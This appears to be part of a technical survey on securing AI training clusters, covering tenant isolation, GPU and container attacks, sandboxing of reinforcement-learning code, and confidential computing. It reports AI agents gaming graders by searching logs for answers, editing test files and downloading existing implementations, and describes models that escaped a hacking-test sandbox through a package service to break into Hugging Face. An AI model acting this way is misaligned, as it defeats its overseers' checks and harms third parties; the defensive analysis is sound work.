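### Slowing a neighbour without reading its data

A tenant can also harm a neighbour by using up the resources of a shared network card. Each card can hold only a limited number of connections and keeps details of recent ones in a small, fast memory. A tenant that opens very many connections pushes other tenants' details out of that memory, which slows the card down. Xing and colleagues cite a related attack in which one or two machines cut other clients' read speed by a factor of eight to ten. Slowing one server this way in a synchronous training job could delay all the others.

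*MTRDMA* (2026) limits how many connections and memory regions each tenant can create. An attack reduced the victim's performance by 94.5% without the limits and by 0.08% with them. The check runs only when a tenant creates a connection or memory region, so it is not involved in data transfers. It worked with up to 256 tenants. But it runs in ordinary software on the server and assumes that the operator manages that software, so a bare-metal tenant could presumably remove it.

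*Noisy Neighbor* (2025) slows down containers according to how heavily they actually use the network card, also without changing the hardware. Clouds commonly give each tenant a virtual copy of the card, but according to *MTRDMA* this separates tenants' traffic without separating their performance.

### Encrypting the traffic

Encryption hides data from someone who taps a cable or controls a switch, which partitions and access lists don't do. How much it reduces performance depends on where it is done. Encrypting on the server's processor would lose most of the benefit of RDMA.

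*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) reports that a programmable switch reached 1.9 gigabits per second with packets carrying 128 bytes of data each. With larger packets, the switch dropped too many to be usable. Unencrypted RDMA writes in the same study ran at 37.2 gigabits per second on a 40-gigabit card.

Network cards are much better suited to the task. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) presents a programmable card that can encrypt RDMA traffic at 100 gigabits per second, a quarter of the speed of the 400-gigabit cards now used for training. If each card has to send 20 gigabytes per step, the transfer takes 1.6 seconds at the lower speed instead of 0.4. If the accelerators are idle during the transfer, the extra 1.2 seconds lengthen a 20-second step by 6%.

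A network card that encrypts as fast as its link would add only a slight delay to each message. The slowdown at 400 gigabits per second and above therefore depends on whether the encryption hardware keeps up, which can't be inferred from a result at 100 gigabits per second. Even encryption that caused no slowdown wouldn't stop some attacks, because a tenant with a stolen key would still look legitimate and a flood of encrypted requests would still overload a card.

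### Container escapes

Programs in containers need access to the host server's driver to use a GPU. The Nvidia Container Toolkit provides this access, and part of it runs with full privileges on the host whenever a GPU container starts. *NVIDIAScape*, published by the cloud-security company Wiz in July 2025, describes a flaw in that part. A privileged helper program accepted settings from the container it was preparing, so a malicious container with a definition file of only three lines could make the helper run the attacker's code. This gave the attacker full control of the host, including the data and models of every other customer on it.

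Nvidia rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.17.8. Operators who could not update at once could switch off the helper. Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May and Nvidia published its bulletin on 15 July, so at least one outside group knew how to escape these containers about two months before most operators did.

The attack on this kind of flaw arrives inside the container image, so keeping a server off the internet does not help. A cloud customer can supply a malicious image directly. In a company's own cluster, an attacker might alter an image in the company's repository or trick a developer into running a malicious one.

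In 2024 Wiz disclosed an earlier flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, which also allowed a takeover of the host. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Wiz later found a way around the fix. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, classes the 2024 flaw as a race condition, in which an attacker changes something after the software checks it but before the software uses it. In July 2026 Nvidia disclosed another race condition in the toolkit. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it 8.5 in *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) and says it could let an attacker gain privileges and run code. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, version 1.19.1 fixes it.

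Wiz concludes that containers shouldn't be the only barrier between tenants and recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells cloud security, but these flaws support its advice. Each was in software that needs high privileges to do its job, so fixing them one at a time doesn't remove the risk. A virtual machine around the containers would have confined the attacker in Wiz's demonstration to a kernel that served only one tenant. Hypervisors have flaws too, and Guo and Tomlinson list escapes from virtual machines as well as from containers, but an attacker would then have to escape both.

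### What the last tenant left in memory

A job can leave readable data in an accelerator's memory. *LeftoverLocals*, a 2024 paper by Sorensen and Khlaaf, showed that one user could recover a language model's answers to another user from a small working memory inside the GPU.

An accelerator that writes 2 terabytes per second can overwrite 80 gigabytes of main memory in 0.04 seconds, a negligible delay for a job that lasts hours. It is harder to find every other place that holds data, including the chip's working memory, the server's own memory and any local disk with a cached checkpoint. If tenants take turns on one accelerator, the system also has to clear the working memory at every turn. Reserving the accelerator for one tenant at a time reduces this to a single thorough clearing at the handover.

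### Flipping bits in a neighbour's memory

Memory chips store bits in rows, each as a small electric charge. If a program accesses one row very rapidly, charge can leak from the rows next to it and flip their bits. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data that it has no permission to write. *GPUHammer* (2025) first demonstrated it on Nvidia GPUs, where corrupting the weights of AI models lowered their accuracy by up to 80%.

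In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the tables that determine which parts of GPU memory a program can use, which let them read and write all of the GPU's memory. They extracted cryptographic keys and language-model weights, then took over the host server. The attack required error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits so that the memory can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. It can slow these GPUs by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of their memory. Two cloud providers that the team checked had left it off by default.

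Nvidia's main advice was to turn ECC on. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) showed that this isn't enough. Its method produced 500 times as many bit flips as the best earlier attack on GPUs, enough for two or three to land in the same block. With ECC on, a workstation GPU suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error makes the card unusable until it is reset, and recovery on cloud systems can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker could disable such a card for perhaps a quarter of the time. The team also took over the host with ECC on. Finding suitable memory cells on the card took four days, and the takeover then took less than two minutes.

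According to OSG (2026), an organisation that pools computing for American researchers, Nvidia's updated guidance is to combine ECC with an IOMMU, use data-centre GPUs where security matters, watch error counts and review who shares a GPU. An IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the server's memory a device can reach. Nvidia says that a properly configured one can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. Following this advice makes the attack rarer but does not rule it out. Lin, Qu and colleagues report one takeover that worked despite an IOMMU, but it relied on a triple flip that ECC did not detect, and they found only one such error with ECC on. The much more common double flips led to a takeover only on servers with the IOMMU switched off.

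None of this shows that an attacker can do the same to a frontier training cluster. All the successful attacks were on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, whereas training accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Lin, Qu and colleagues found no flips on the one HBM card they tried, an A30. They also found none on several other cards, including newer GPUs that use GDDR6. But they tested only 1 gigabyte on each card, and they suggest that more sophisticated patterns might work. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the same research group went from damaging a model's accuracy to defeating the recommended defence. An operator who keeps strangers off the accelerators that hold valuable weights doesn't have to rely on future attacks failing against HBM.

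### The controller below the operating system

Most servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard. Administrators use it to restart or repair a server remotely, even if the main operating system has crashed. Guo and Tomlinson explain that a BMC can also change start-up settings, install firmware and control how the server boots.

Whoever controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can choose which operating system starts or alter the firmware that runs before it. The operating system can't reliably detect this, since it starts later and depends on that firmware. Guo and Tomlinson list known BMC weaknesses that leak passwords, give full remote access or let attackers reach the host. Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025) records fixes in September 2025 for flaws in the BMCs of its DGX and HGX AI servers.

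BMCs need their own network because they are reachable on every server. If tenants' machines could contact them, one flaw could give a tenant control of the whole cluster without breaking any container or hypervisor. Operators should also block traffic between BMCs, because an intruder who takes over one from inside its server could otherwise move on to the rest. They should let administrators in only through a few guarded machines and restrict the internal link between each server and its own BMC.

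*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the most protected class of system. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports that Lava Labs ranks insecure management networks fourth among ten risks to AI infrastructure, with firmware tampering first and weak networks between accelerators second. Lava Labs considers all three hard to detect and capable of affecting a whole cluster.

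### A rented cluster where nobody trusts anybody

Guo and Tomlinson call the mutual distrust between users, model owners and operators in shared AI data centres a three-way "trust dilemma". For example, a developer might rent 100 servers to train a valuable model in a cloud where other customers rent the rest.

The threat from other customers is the easiest for the developer to address. It can insist on whole servers, its own network partition and separate storage. No other customer's code then runs on its accelerators, which prevents those customers from using container escapes or Rowhammer against it, or from reading leftover data during the run. To attack the developer, another customer would have to compromise the switches, the software that configures them or the management network, which are still shared.

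Bare-metal rental puts the operator at greater risk. A customer with full control of a server can try to alter its firmware, and Guo and Tomlinson list bare-metal rental among the ways such attacks become feasible. The customer can also send forged RDMA packets that a hypervisor might have prevented. A virtual machine that fills the whole server would protect the firmware better and still keep other customers off the server, but the customer would have to trust the operator's hypervisor. Alternatively, the operator can leave the customer in control of the server and enforce the network rules on a network card that has its own processor and that only the operator can configure. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* suggests using such a card to issue short-lived keys that cover only the memory a tenant needs. In either case, the operator should compare each server's firmware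 with a known good copy before the next customer gets it.

Isolation does almost nothing to protect the developer from the operator. The operator runs the hypervisor, the subnet manager and the BMCs, so its administrators can change every boundary in the earlier table. The same is true of a separate cluster if the operator's staff run it. The developer has to rely on contracts and audits, use hardware that hides data from the operator (a different mechanism with its own limits), or own the machines.

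### One owner, several teams

A developer that owns its cluster has no other customers to keep out, and the only operators it needs to guard against are its own administrators. It still needs strong isolation between teams, because an attacker with one employee's password can go wherever that employee's jobs can. A compromised software package, or an AI agent that misuses its permissions, can start with the same access. Developers may be inclined to leave this isolation weak because colleagues share data and want to borrow each other's accelerators.

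The owner can maintain the boundary with less overhead than a cloud can, because it knows what runs where. Most experiments don't need the frontier model's weights, so their containers can share servers, preferably inside virtual machines, in a partition with no route to the weights. The main training run gets its own servers, partition and storage. Servers that move between the two groups go through the same cleaning and firmware check as in a cloud. The owner can also limit the main run to container images it has built and checked itself, which a cloud that accepts customers' images can't do.

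Isolation cannot divide a single training job. Its accelerators have to exchange gradients constantly and at full speed, and FAI found that the networks between them lack the points where conventional standards assume an operator can inspect traffic and enforce rules. An intruder on one of the job's servers can therefore probably read or corrupt what the others send it, and may be able to reach their memory too. In practice, the isolation boundary has to surround the whole job, and everything inside it, even a minor monitoring tool on one node, needs the same protection as the weights.

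## Running untrusted code near a training cluster

Training a model to predict text requires only data and connected accelerators. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks also requires somewhere to run programs. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Usually the only reliable way to score a program is to run it, and there are too many programs for people to read each one first.

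*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trains models on coding tasks. Each task consists of a software project, a description of a problem in it and a set of tests. The model works in a sandbox, a temporary environment meant to contain whatever the code does, and alternates between generating text and running commands. When it stops, the training software applies its changes to a clean copy of the project in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. The test result becomes the reward, and the software deletes both sandboxes.

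Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes this way for 122 training runs in two weeks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3 million a day on roughly 160 servers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with up to 380,000 running at once.

Untrusted code can do damage even without an attacker. At DeepSeek, one agent crashed the kernel by running an ordinary text search over the whole file system. Another filled tens of gigabytes of storage by running a command that prints endlessly. Agents also searched logs for leftover answers, since training that rewards passing a test can reward cheating on it.

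### From the accelerators to the grader and back

The accelerators generate each command, and a controlling program passes it to the sandbox. DeepSeek treats its GPU servers as trusted and its sandboxes as untrusted, and allows traffic between them only through one gateway. Amazon runs its sandboxes on the training cluster's CPU servers, and the controlling programs connect to each sandbox directly. For sandboxes that were already running, direct connections cut the median wait for the first command from 2.3 seconds to 0.05 seconds. But in a check of an earlier version, an unrelated program on the cluster was able to run commands in the sandboxes. Amazon now gives each sandbox its own access token and restricts which machines can connect.

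Every sandbox also needs an image containing its operating system, project and tools. DeepSeek stores these images on the distributed file system that its training workloads already use. This avoids building a separate distribution system, but it connects the sandbox servers to important storage. Shared file systems often trust the machines that mount them, so an intruder who took over a sandbox server might be able to read more than images.

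Some tasks need software or information that isn't in the image. DeepSeek sets network rules for each sandbox, so a sandbox might be able to reach Python's package index but not JavaScript's. Other tasks require the live web. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, describes training the model on questions that it answers using a search tool, which connects to the internet through an outside provider.

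Finally, the grader has to read files that untrusted code produced. Reflection grades office work such as reports and spreadsheets in a separate, trusted sandbox. Amazon's software discards any changes to the files that configure the tests, because an earlier agent had used one of those files to bypass the tests. The training software uses the reward to change the weights, so someone who can tamper with a grader can influence the model without reaching an accelerator. The reward therefore needs at least as much protection as the other data on this path.

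| Where the boundary opens | Why developers open it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and their output | The model has to act and see the result | Other programs send commands, or malicious output attacks the controlling program |
| Images on shared storage | Servers don't have to copy every image in full | A compromised sandbox server reads other stored data |
| Package stores and web search | The image lacks something the task needs | Code finds a way out, or the model finds the answer |
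| Files sent to the grader | The reward depends on them | Altered tests or files earn undeserved rewards |
| Logs | Engineers need to find faults | Output fills the storage, or old logs reveal answers |

### Choosing a sandbox

Two options fall between an ordinary container, which shares the server's kernel, and a full virtual machine. A container with a filtered kernel, such as Google's gVisor, sends its requests to an extra program that handles most of them and passes only a few to the real kernel. A microVM is a virtual machine with only the few devices that most server programs need, so it starts faster and uses less memory than a full one.

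Amazon's containers took a median of 2.2 seconds to create, or 3.7 seconds with restrictions on incoming and outgoing traffic. Having to fetch the container's image often adds more time than these restrictions do. In a separate set of measurements, creation took 4.1 seconds if the server already had the image and 17.4 seconds if it had to fetch it.

A microVM can start faster than a container if the system restores it from a saved snapshot. Yan and colleagues measured a start time of 0.08 seconds for CubeSandbox, an open-source system that does this, although with a smaller sandbox. Under load, CubeSandbox's best run delivered 91% of nearly 10,000 sandboxes requested at once, while Amazon's own system delivered all 10,000. Yan's team had tuned its own system more and says that its CubeSandbox setup may not have been optimal.

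Containers have a clearer advantage in density. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server. A server can hold this many because sandboxes mostly wait for the model, and about 90% use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request. Memory is harder to share. Each microVM may keep its own copy of files that the server has already loaded, and removing this duplication cut DeepSeek's peak memory use by 40%. DeepSeek also runs its containers inside larger virtual machines as a second barrier.

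*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut et al., 2026) compares containers, a commercial sandbox service and ordinary cloud virtual machines. Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110. When the task included downloading a project, changing it and running its tests, the gap between the sandbox service and the virtual machine shrank to a factor of 1.9. An attempt with 150 actions took 42.5 seconds on the slowest option and 23.4 on the fastest, excluding the model's computation. Over a million attempts, that difference adds up to 5,316 hours of sandbox time. The team works for Daytona, which sells sandboxes, so it has an interest in showing that the choice matters.

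Those hours are much cheaper than accelerator hours. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs in three of Amazon's four groups of runs. If stronger isolation doubled the cost of the sandboxes, it would add at most 4% of the GPU cost in those groups. Amazon's accelerators also train on finished attempts while others are still running, which reduces the effect of start-up delays. Waiting for a sandbox for attempting a task took up at most 0.9% of the time in a training step, and waiting for a fresh grading sandbox took up 4.5% to 6.8%.

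| Type | Start-up | Density | Overhead | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | 2.2 to 3.7 seconds at Amazon | At least 3,200 per server at DeepSeek | Lowest | One kernel flaw can expose everything on the server |
| Container with a filtered kernel | No comparable measurement | No comparable measurement | Slower requests to the system; some software doesn't work | An attacker usually has to defeat the filter first |
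| MicroVM | 0.08 seconds from a snapshot, in one test | At least 800 per server at DeepSeek | More memory; needs support for virtual machines | An attacker has to break out of the virtual machine |
| Separate machines | Depends on the sandboxes they run | Depends on the sandboxes they run | Extra servers and a longer network path | An attacker who takes over the server still has to cross a network boundary |

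Compatibility seems to be the main difficulty with filtered kernels. Reflection moved some tasks from gVisor to microVMs because of it, and Yan and colleagues note that gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that blocks their sandboxes' outbound traffic. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports using a microVM for every task, with more than 100,000 sandboxes across training and evaluation. By contrast, *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) replaces containers with a few basic kernel features to prepare environments faster.

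Amazon stayed with ordinary containers, partly because microVMs would have required whole physical servers or virtual machines inside virtual machines. The model's code has administrator rights within its container and shares a kernel with other workloads. Yan and colleagues say they don't claim to protect against a malicious co-tenant. The runs they describe trained an openly available model, so there was less to steal. This arrangement would be hard to justify on a cluster that holds a frontier model's weights, given the container escapes described in the previous section.

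### A cluster just for agents' code

Separate machines can add a boundary around any of these sandboxes. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, an August report from the information company Thomson Reuters, describe three clusters:

- The primary cluster prepares data, manages jobs and keeps the authoritative copies of models and datasets.
- The GPU cluster, rented from a different cloud company, trains and runs models.
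- The evaluation cluster runs code that agents write during tests. Its sandboxes can't send data to outside networks and have no route to internal systems.

Chen and colleagues stress that routine training and agent-written code run in physically separate environments, so the separation doesn't depend on policy alone. If code escaped from a sandbox in the evaluation cluster, it would be on a machine that does no training and has no route to the machines that do. A flaw in the container software would be much less serious there than on a shared server. They call the evaluation cluster "air-gapped", but the software that runs the tests is on the primary cluster and has to send commands and collect results, so some controlled connection presumably remains.

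The separation also has an important exception during reinforcement learning, when some of the model's shell commands run on the training cluster itself. They run in sandboxes made with Apptainer, a container system common in scientific computing. Chen and colleagues say they chose Apptainer because of that cluster's constraints. The sandboxes have no network connection, can't see the server's files and can write only to a temporary folder. These restrictions are sensible, but the commands still use the server's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let them escape the sandbox and reach the rest of the cluster.

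Evaluation is easier to move elsewhere than reinforcement learning because a test can take an extra hour without holding up training. But DeepSeek's gateway shows that reinforcement learning can also work across a network boundary at very large scale. The delay is small if the machines are close together. An extra 10 milliseconds per command adds 1.5 seconds to an attempt with 150 commands. In Amazon's traces, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model, so a slightly longer network path would add little to the total time.

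The cost doesn't have to exclude smaller developers either. Thomson's technical team had at most three dozen people and 368 GPUs. But it started from openly available models, so its weights were probably a less attractive target than a frontier developer's.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking abilities got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

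OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". Its only permitted network access was to an internal service that supplied software packages and fetched them from public package stores when necessary. This design is common, but it still connects the sandbox indirectly to anything the permitted service can reach. A network diagram can therefore be misleading even if it correctly shows no line from the sandbox to the internet. Designers also have to trace the connections out of each permitted service and assume that an attacker might control that service.

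Sometimes a sandbox lacks the restriction its label claims. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access, and all six could reach the internet because only a modified version of the software installed the block. Amazon's software now applies the label only if it also installs the blocking rules. Trying to open a website from inside the sandbox will reveal a missing block but may not reveal an indirect route through a package service.

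OpenAI immediately imposed strict infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it fixed the weaknesses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release. In late August, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and only some research work was slowly resuming. OpenAI said the work had caused significant cost and delays, but it was also preparing for the hacking abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so the delay can't be attributed to the incident alone.

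In its technical report, also from August, OpenAI set out lasting changes to its research clusters, some of them still in progress:

- High-risk or untrusted code from models has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two independent sets of network controls surround that code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network restrictions.
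- High-risk work can't reach the internet directly or through another system. It may use only a service that provides cached copies of internet content, and only where a particular task needs it.
- Engineers are isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach.

These changes address the right problem because they treat the supporting services as part of the boundary. They also replace a single barrier with several, and OpenAI says its design assumes that any one server or service may be compromised. Whether the cached service is safe enough depends on details such as who can add content to it and whether the machine that answers the sandboxes' requests can connect to the internet.

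### Supplying packages without an open route

On a strict view, an environment that can reach any package service isn't sealed. OpenAI's technical report largely supports this view, acknowledging that removing direct internet access was not enough while code could still reach shared services. Package services are also hard to secure because they handle many file formats, accept requests from every sandbox and often need their own internet connection to fetch new packages.

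Developers keep outbound connections because software projects depend on other people's code. A model that can't install a missing library may fail a task it could otherwise solve, and the training software will then penalise a good solution. This seems to be rare when engineers prepare the image well. When Amazon blocked outbound traffic, only 11 of 500 reference solutions to a standard set of programming tasks received a different verdict. Before training, Amazon checks that each reference solution passes under the job's actual conditions, so it can identify such tasks.

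Open package access can also make training worse. Agents at DeepSeek used it to download existing implementations of the feature they were supposed to write, sometimes by installing a newer release of the same package. Blocking package access for tasks that don't need it therefore improves both reward quality and security.

**Frozen package sets** put everything a task needs into its image before the task starts. Reflection identifies each image for its office tasks by a digest, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. *LEGO-RL* (2026) combines fixed package versions with read-only tools and a fresh sandbox for every attempt. The main drawback is the preparation. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 task-specific workspaces. DeepSeek stores the operating system, the project and the tools as separate layers, so it can update one tool without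 rebuilding every image that contains it.

Frozen sets of packages can also save time. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of small snapshots that together cover most of the packages agents use. Sandboxes started 3 to 22 times faster than with existing approaches, and total running time fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. But a frozen set doesn't suit tasks in which the model has to choose a library itself. Building the images also still requires internet access, so it should be done on separate machines under separate accounts. DeepSeek already uses separate accounts for the agents that build environments and the agents that later work in them, and it removes leftover data so that answers don't end up in the image.

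**One-way import** allows a wider choice of packages. A machine outside the protected area downloads and checks them, then copies them to an internal store that can't open connections to the outside. Sandboxes can read from the store but not write to it. A malicious package might still get in, but it couldn't use the store to send data out. Researchers would wait for packages that nobody had imported before, perhaps minutes if the checks are automatic and days if a person has to approve each one.

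**Single-use mirrors** give each task its own temporary package store, which the operator deletes along with the sandbox. Code that takes over the mirror can't use it to attack other tasks or leave messages for them. Full copies for thousands of sandboxes would take up a lot of space, but the mirrors could share read-only files and load them only when needed. DeepSeek's sandboxes already load images this way, and in a sample they read only 4% to 13% of the data. The mirror must not have an internet connection, because code that takes it over could use that connection to reach the internet.

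Developers can combine these methods, using frozen images for most programming tasks and a single-use mirror, filled by one-way import, for tasks that involve choosing software. Tests of hacking ability should have the least access, even if that makes some tasks impossible, because the model must look for weaknesses in software and could look for them in any service it can reach.

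## Encrypting data inside the accelerators

Isolation and sandboxes keep other people's code away from the model weights, but whoever runs the servers can still read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running a job in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter.

Encryption inside the accelerators fills a gap left by two older methods, encryption in storage, which protects a checkpoint on a disk, and encryption in transit, which protects data on a network cable. Neither protects data while a program is using it, because ordinary arithmetic needs unencrypted numbers. The accelerator therefore processes the data in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists two guarantees that an enclave can offer: confidentiality, and evidence that the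 output came from the program the operator claims to have run.

Nvidia's accelerators process data in unencrypted form. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory, where hardware firewalls block access from outside. Data is encrypted on its way in and out of the GPU, so protection hardly slows arithmetic but can slow communication a great deal.

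### A protected job from start to finish

Nvidia's system needs an enclave on the server's main processor (CPU) as well as one on the GPU. The CPU enclave is a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV. The steps below combine Gu and colleagues' analysis of the H100 with the attestation procedure in *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026).

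1. **Secure boot.** The CPU records fingerprints of the virtual machine's firmware and operating system. On the GPU, a small security processor starts first and checks Nvidia's signature on the remaining firmware before launching it. The GPU and its driver then agree on keys for their later communication.
2. **Attestation.** The virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number and fingerprints of its firmware. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. The signing key can be traced to an identity key that Nvidia builds into each chip. A verifier checks the signature, asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the fingerprints with Nvidia's reference values. The CPU signs a similar report about the virtual machine.
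3. **Key release.** If both reports satisfy the owner's policy, a separate service releases the keys that decrypt the weights and data.
4. **Transfer to the GPU.** The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory. The CPU therefore puts an encrypted copy of the data in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it.
5. **Computation.** The GPU works on plain data behind its firewall.
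6. **Export.** The GPU encrypts its results before they return through the staging buffer. The virtual machine decrypts them, then encrypts them again before saving them to disk or sending them over a network.

In step 3, EnclaveX releases keys only to a particular application, rather than to the whole confidential virtual machine. Many operators manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system for running containers, and its administrators can normally open a command line inside the virtual machine. If the keys were available to the whole machine, such an administrator could read the data despite the encryption. To identify the application, a module in the virtual machine's kernel signs a fingerprint of the running program, and the key service checks the fingerprint against the owner's policy. EnclaveX also disables the functions that copy a program's memory to a file.

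### What the owner still has to trust

This arrangement keeps data from many of the people and components that still have control under isolation. In its threat model, Nvidia assumes that an attacker may control the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the baseboard management controller, and may try to replace the GPU's firmware.

The owner still has to trust Nvidia, and either Intel or AMD, to design the chips correctly and protect their signing keys. Gu and colleagues found this hard to assess because most of Nvidia's system is proprietary. They had to infer what some parts do from patents and from messages between components.

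The owner also has to trust the software inside the virtual machine. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. If the owner unknowingly includes a malicious package in an approved image, that package gets the same access to the weights as the rest of the job.

A tenant running a job on several GPUs also relies on the operator for the layout of its network. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested Nvidia's B300, part of the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's Hopper generation. The operator's software configures the switches between the GPUs, and the tenant can't verify that software or the routes it sets. Encryption should keep misdirected data unreadable. None of these protections stops an operator from turning the machine off.

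### Where the time goes

The table shows how protection affects individual operations. Yin and Wang measured the first two on a B300. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the others on B200s, which are also Blackwell chips.

| Operation | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplication | 1,574 trillion operations per second | 1,570 trillion |
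| Copy from CPU memory to one GPU | 55.5 gigabytes per second | 11.3 |
| Send the GPU one command | 3.5 microseconds | 15.7 |
| Add up values across four GPUs | 185 gigabytes per second | 156 |
| Send a small message to another GPU | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 |

Protected mode has almost no effect on arithmetic speed. It slows copies between the CPU and GPU the most, partly because the CPU has to encrypt the data and partly because of how the staging buffer works. Programs normally start several copies at once and keep working while they run. In protected mode, a program's copies mostly run one at a time, and the program has to wait for each.

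An inference job, which uses a trained model to answer requests, can avoid most of this. It copies the weights to the GPU once and keeps them there, then sends in users' text and gets back a few bytes for each token it generates.

Even then, the delays can add up. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation. Each command took roughly 12 microseconds longer, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step and cut throughput by a third. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of commands and starting it with a single command. In a test program with 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it used a recording.

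### How much inference slows down

Nvidia says in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) that protected systems reach 98% of normal performance. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, got similar results with well-tuned software. Performance was much worse in other tests, including those in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

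| Source | Hardware | Model | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100 (older generation) | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | Answers take about 21% and 27–30% longer |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 (older generation) | Llama 3.1 8B | 35–63% throughput overhead |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Several, up to 120 billion parameters | 1–28% lower throughput |
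| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% or 3% lower throughput |
| Nvidia (vendor's figure) | Its own protected systems | Not specified here | 2% lower performance |

Schambach and colleagues call EnclaveX's own overhead negligible, but their baseline is a virtual machine that is already confidential. The figure in the table uses an unprotected virtual machine as the baseline, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to use confidential computing at all. Their test used a small model, a fast chip and short answers, which raised the relative overhead because fixed delays made up a large part of each step. The overhead fell as the GPU handled more requests at once.

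Software accounts for much of the remaining spread. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, normally copies out one step's results while it prepares the next. This shortened each step by about 3 milliseconds on an unprotected B300 but lengthened it by about 4 on a protected one, where the copying couldn't overlap with other work. Yin and Wang turned the feature off with a single setting, which raised protected throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The unprotected system reached 4,522, so the throughput loss from protection fell from 21% to 9%.

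Asad and Grunseid instead moved the waiting to a separate thread so the main program could continue. With this and other changes, a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 lost about 1% in most tests. This isn't directly comparable with the 34–39% loss in the table, which came from a much smaller model. But they also report that the separate thread cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection.

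Nvidia's 98% is therefore plausible for a well-tuned system with a suitable workload, but a developer who simply turns protection on may lose far more performance. Even on Asad and Grunseid's tuned system of eight B200s, the loss rose to 14% when answers were short, because the GPUs then spent more of their time processing prompts, which requires heavy communication between them. Yin and Wang's 1% figure came from a test with few requests, in which the GPU had spare capacity.

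Faster chips can have a larger relative loss. The same kind of workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell card, and 26% on a B300. The B300 finished its arithmetic sooner, but the staging buffer was no faster.

### Training within one server

Training involves much more communication between GPUs. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest arrangement, in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model.

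The GPUs pass pieces of the gradient around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each exchange takes 2(*n* − 1) rounds, and in every round each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. If a training step includes *k* exchanges, then:

cryptographic operations per GPU = 4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

ResNet-50, an image model, needed 5 exchanges per step, or 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, needed 142 exchanges, or 1,704 operations. Across six models on four GPUs, protection made a training step 8.7 times as long on average. GPT-2 XL's steps took 41.6 times as long, but combining its gradients into fewer, larger exchanges reduced this to about 3 times.

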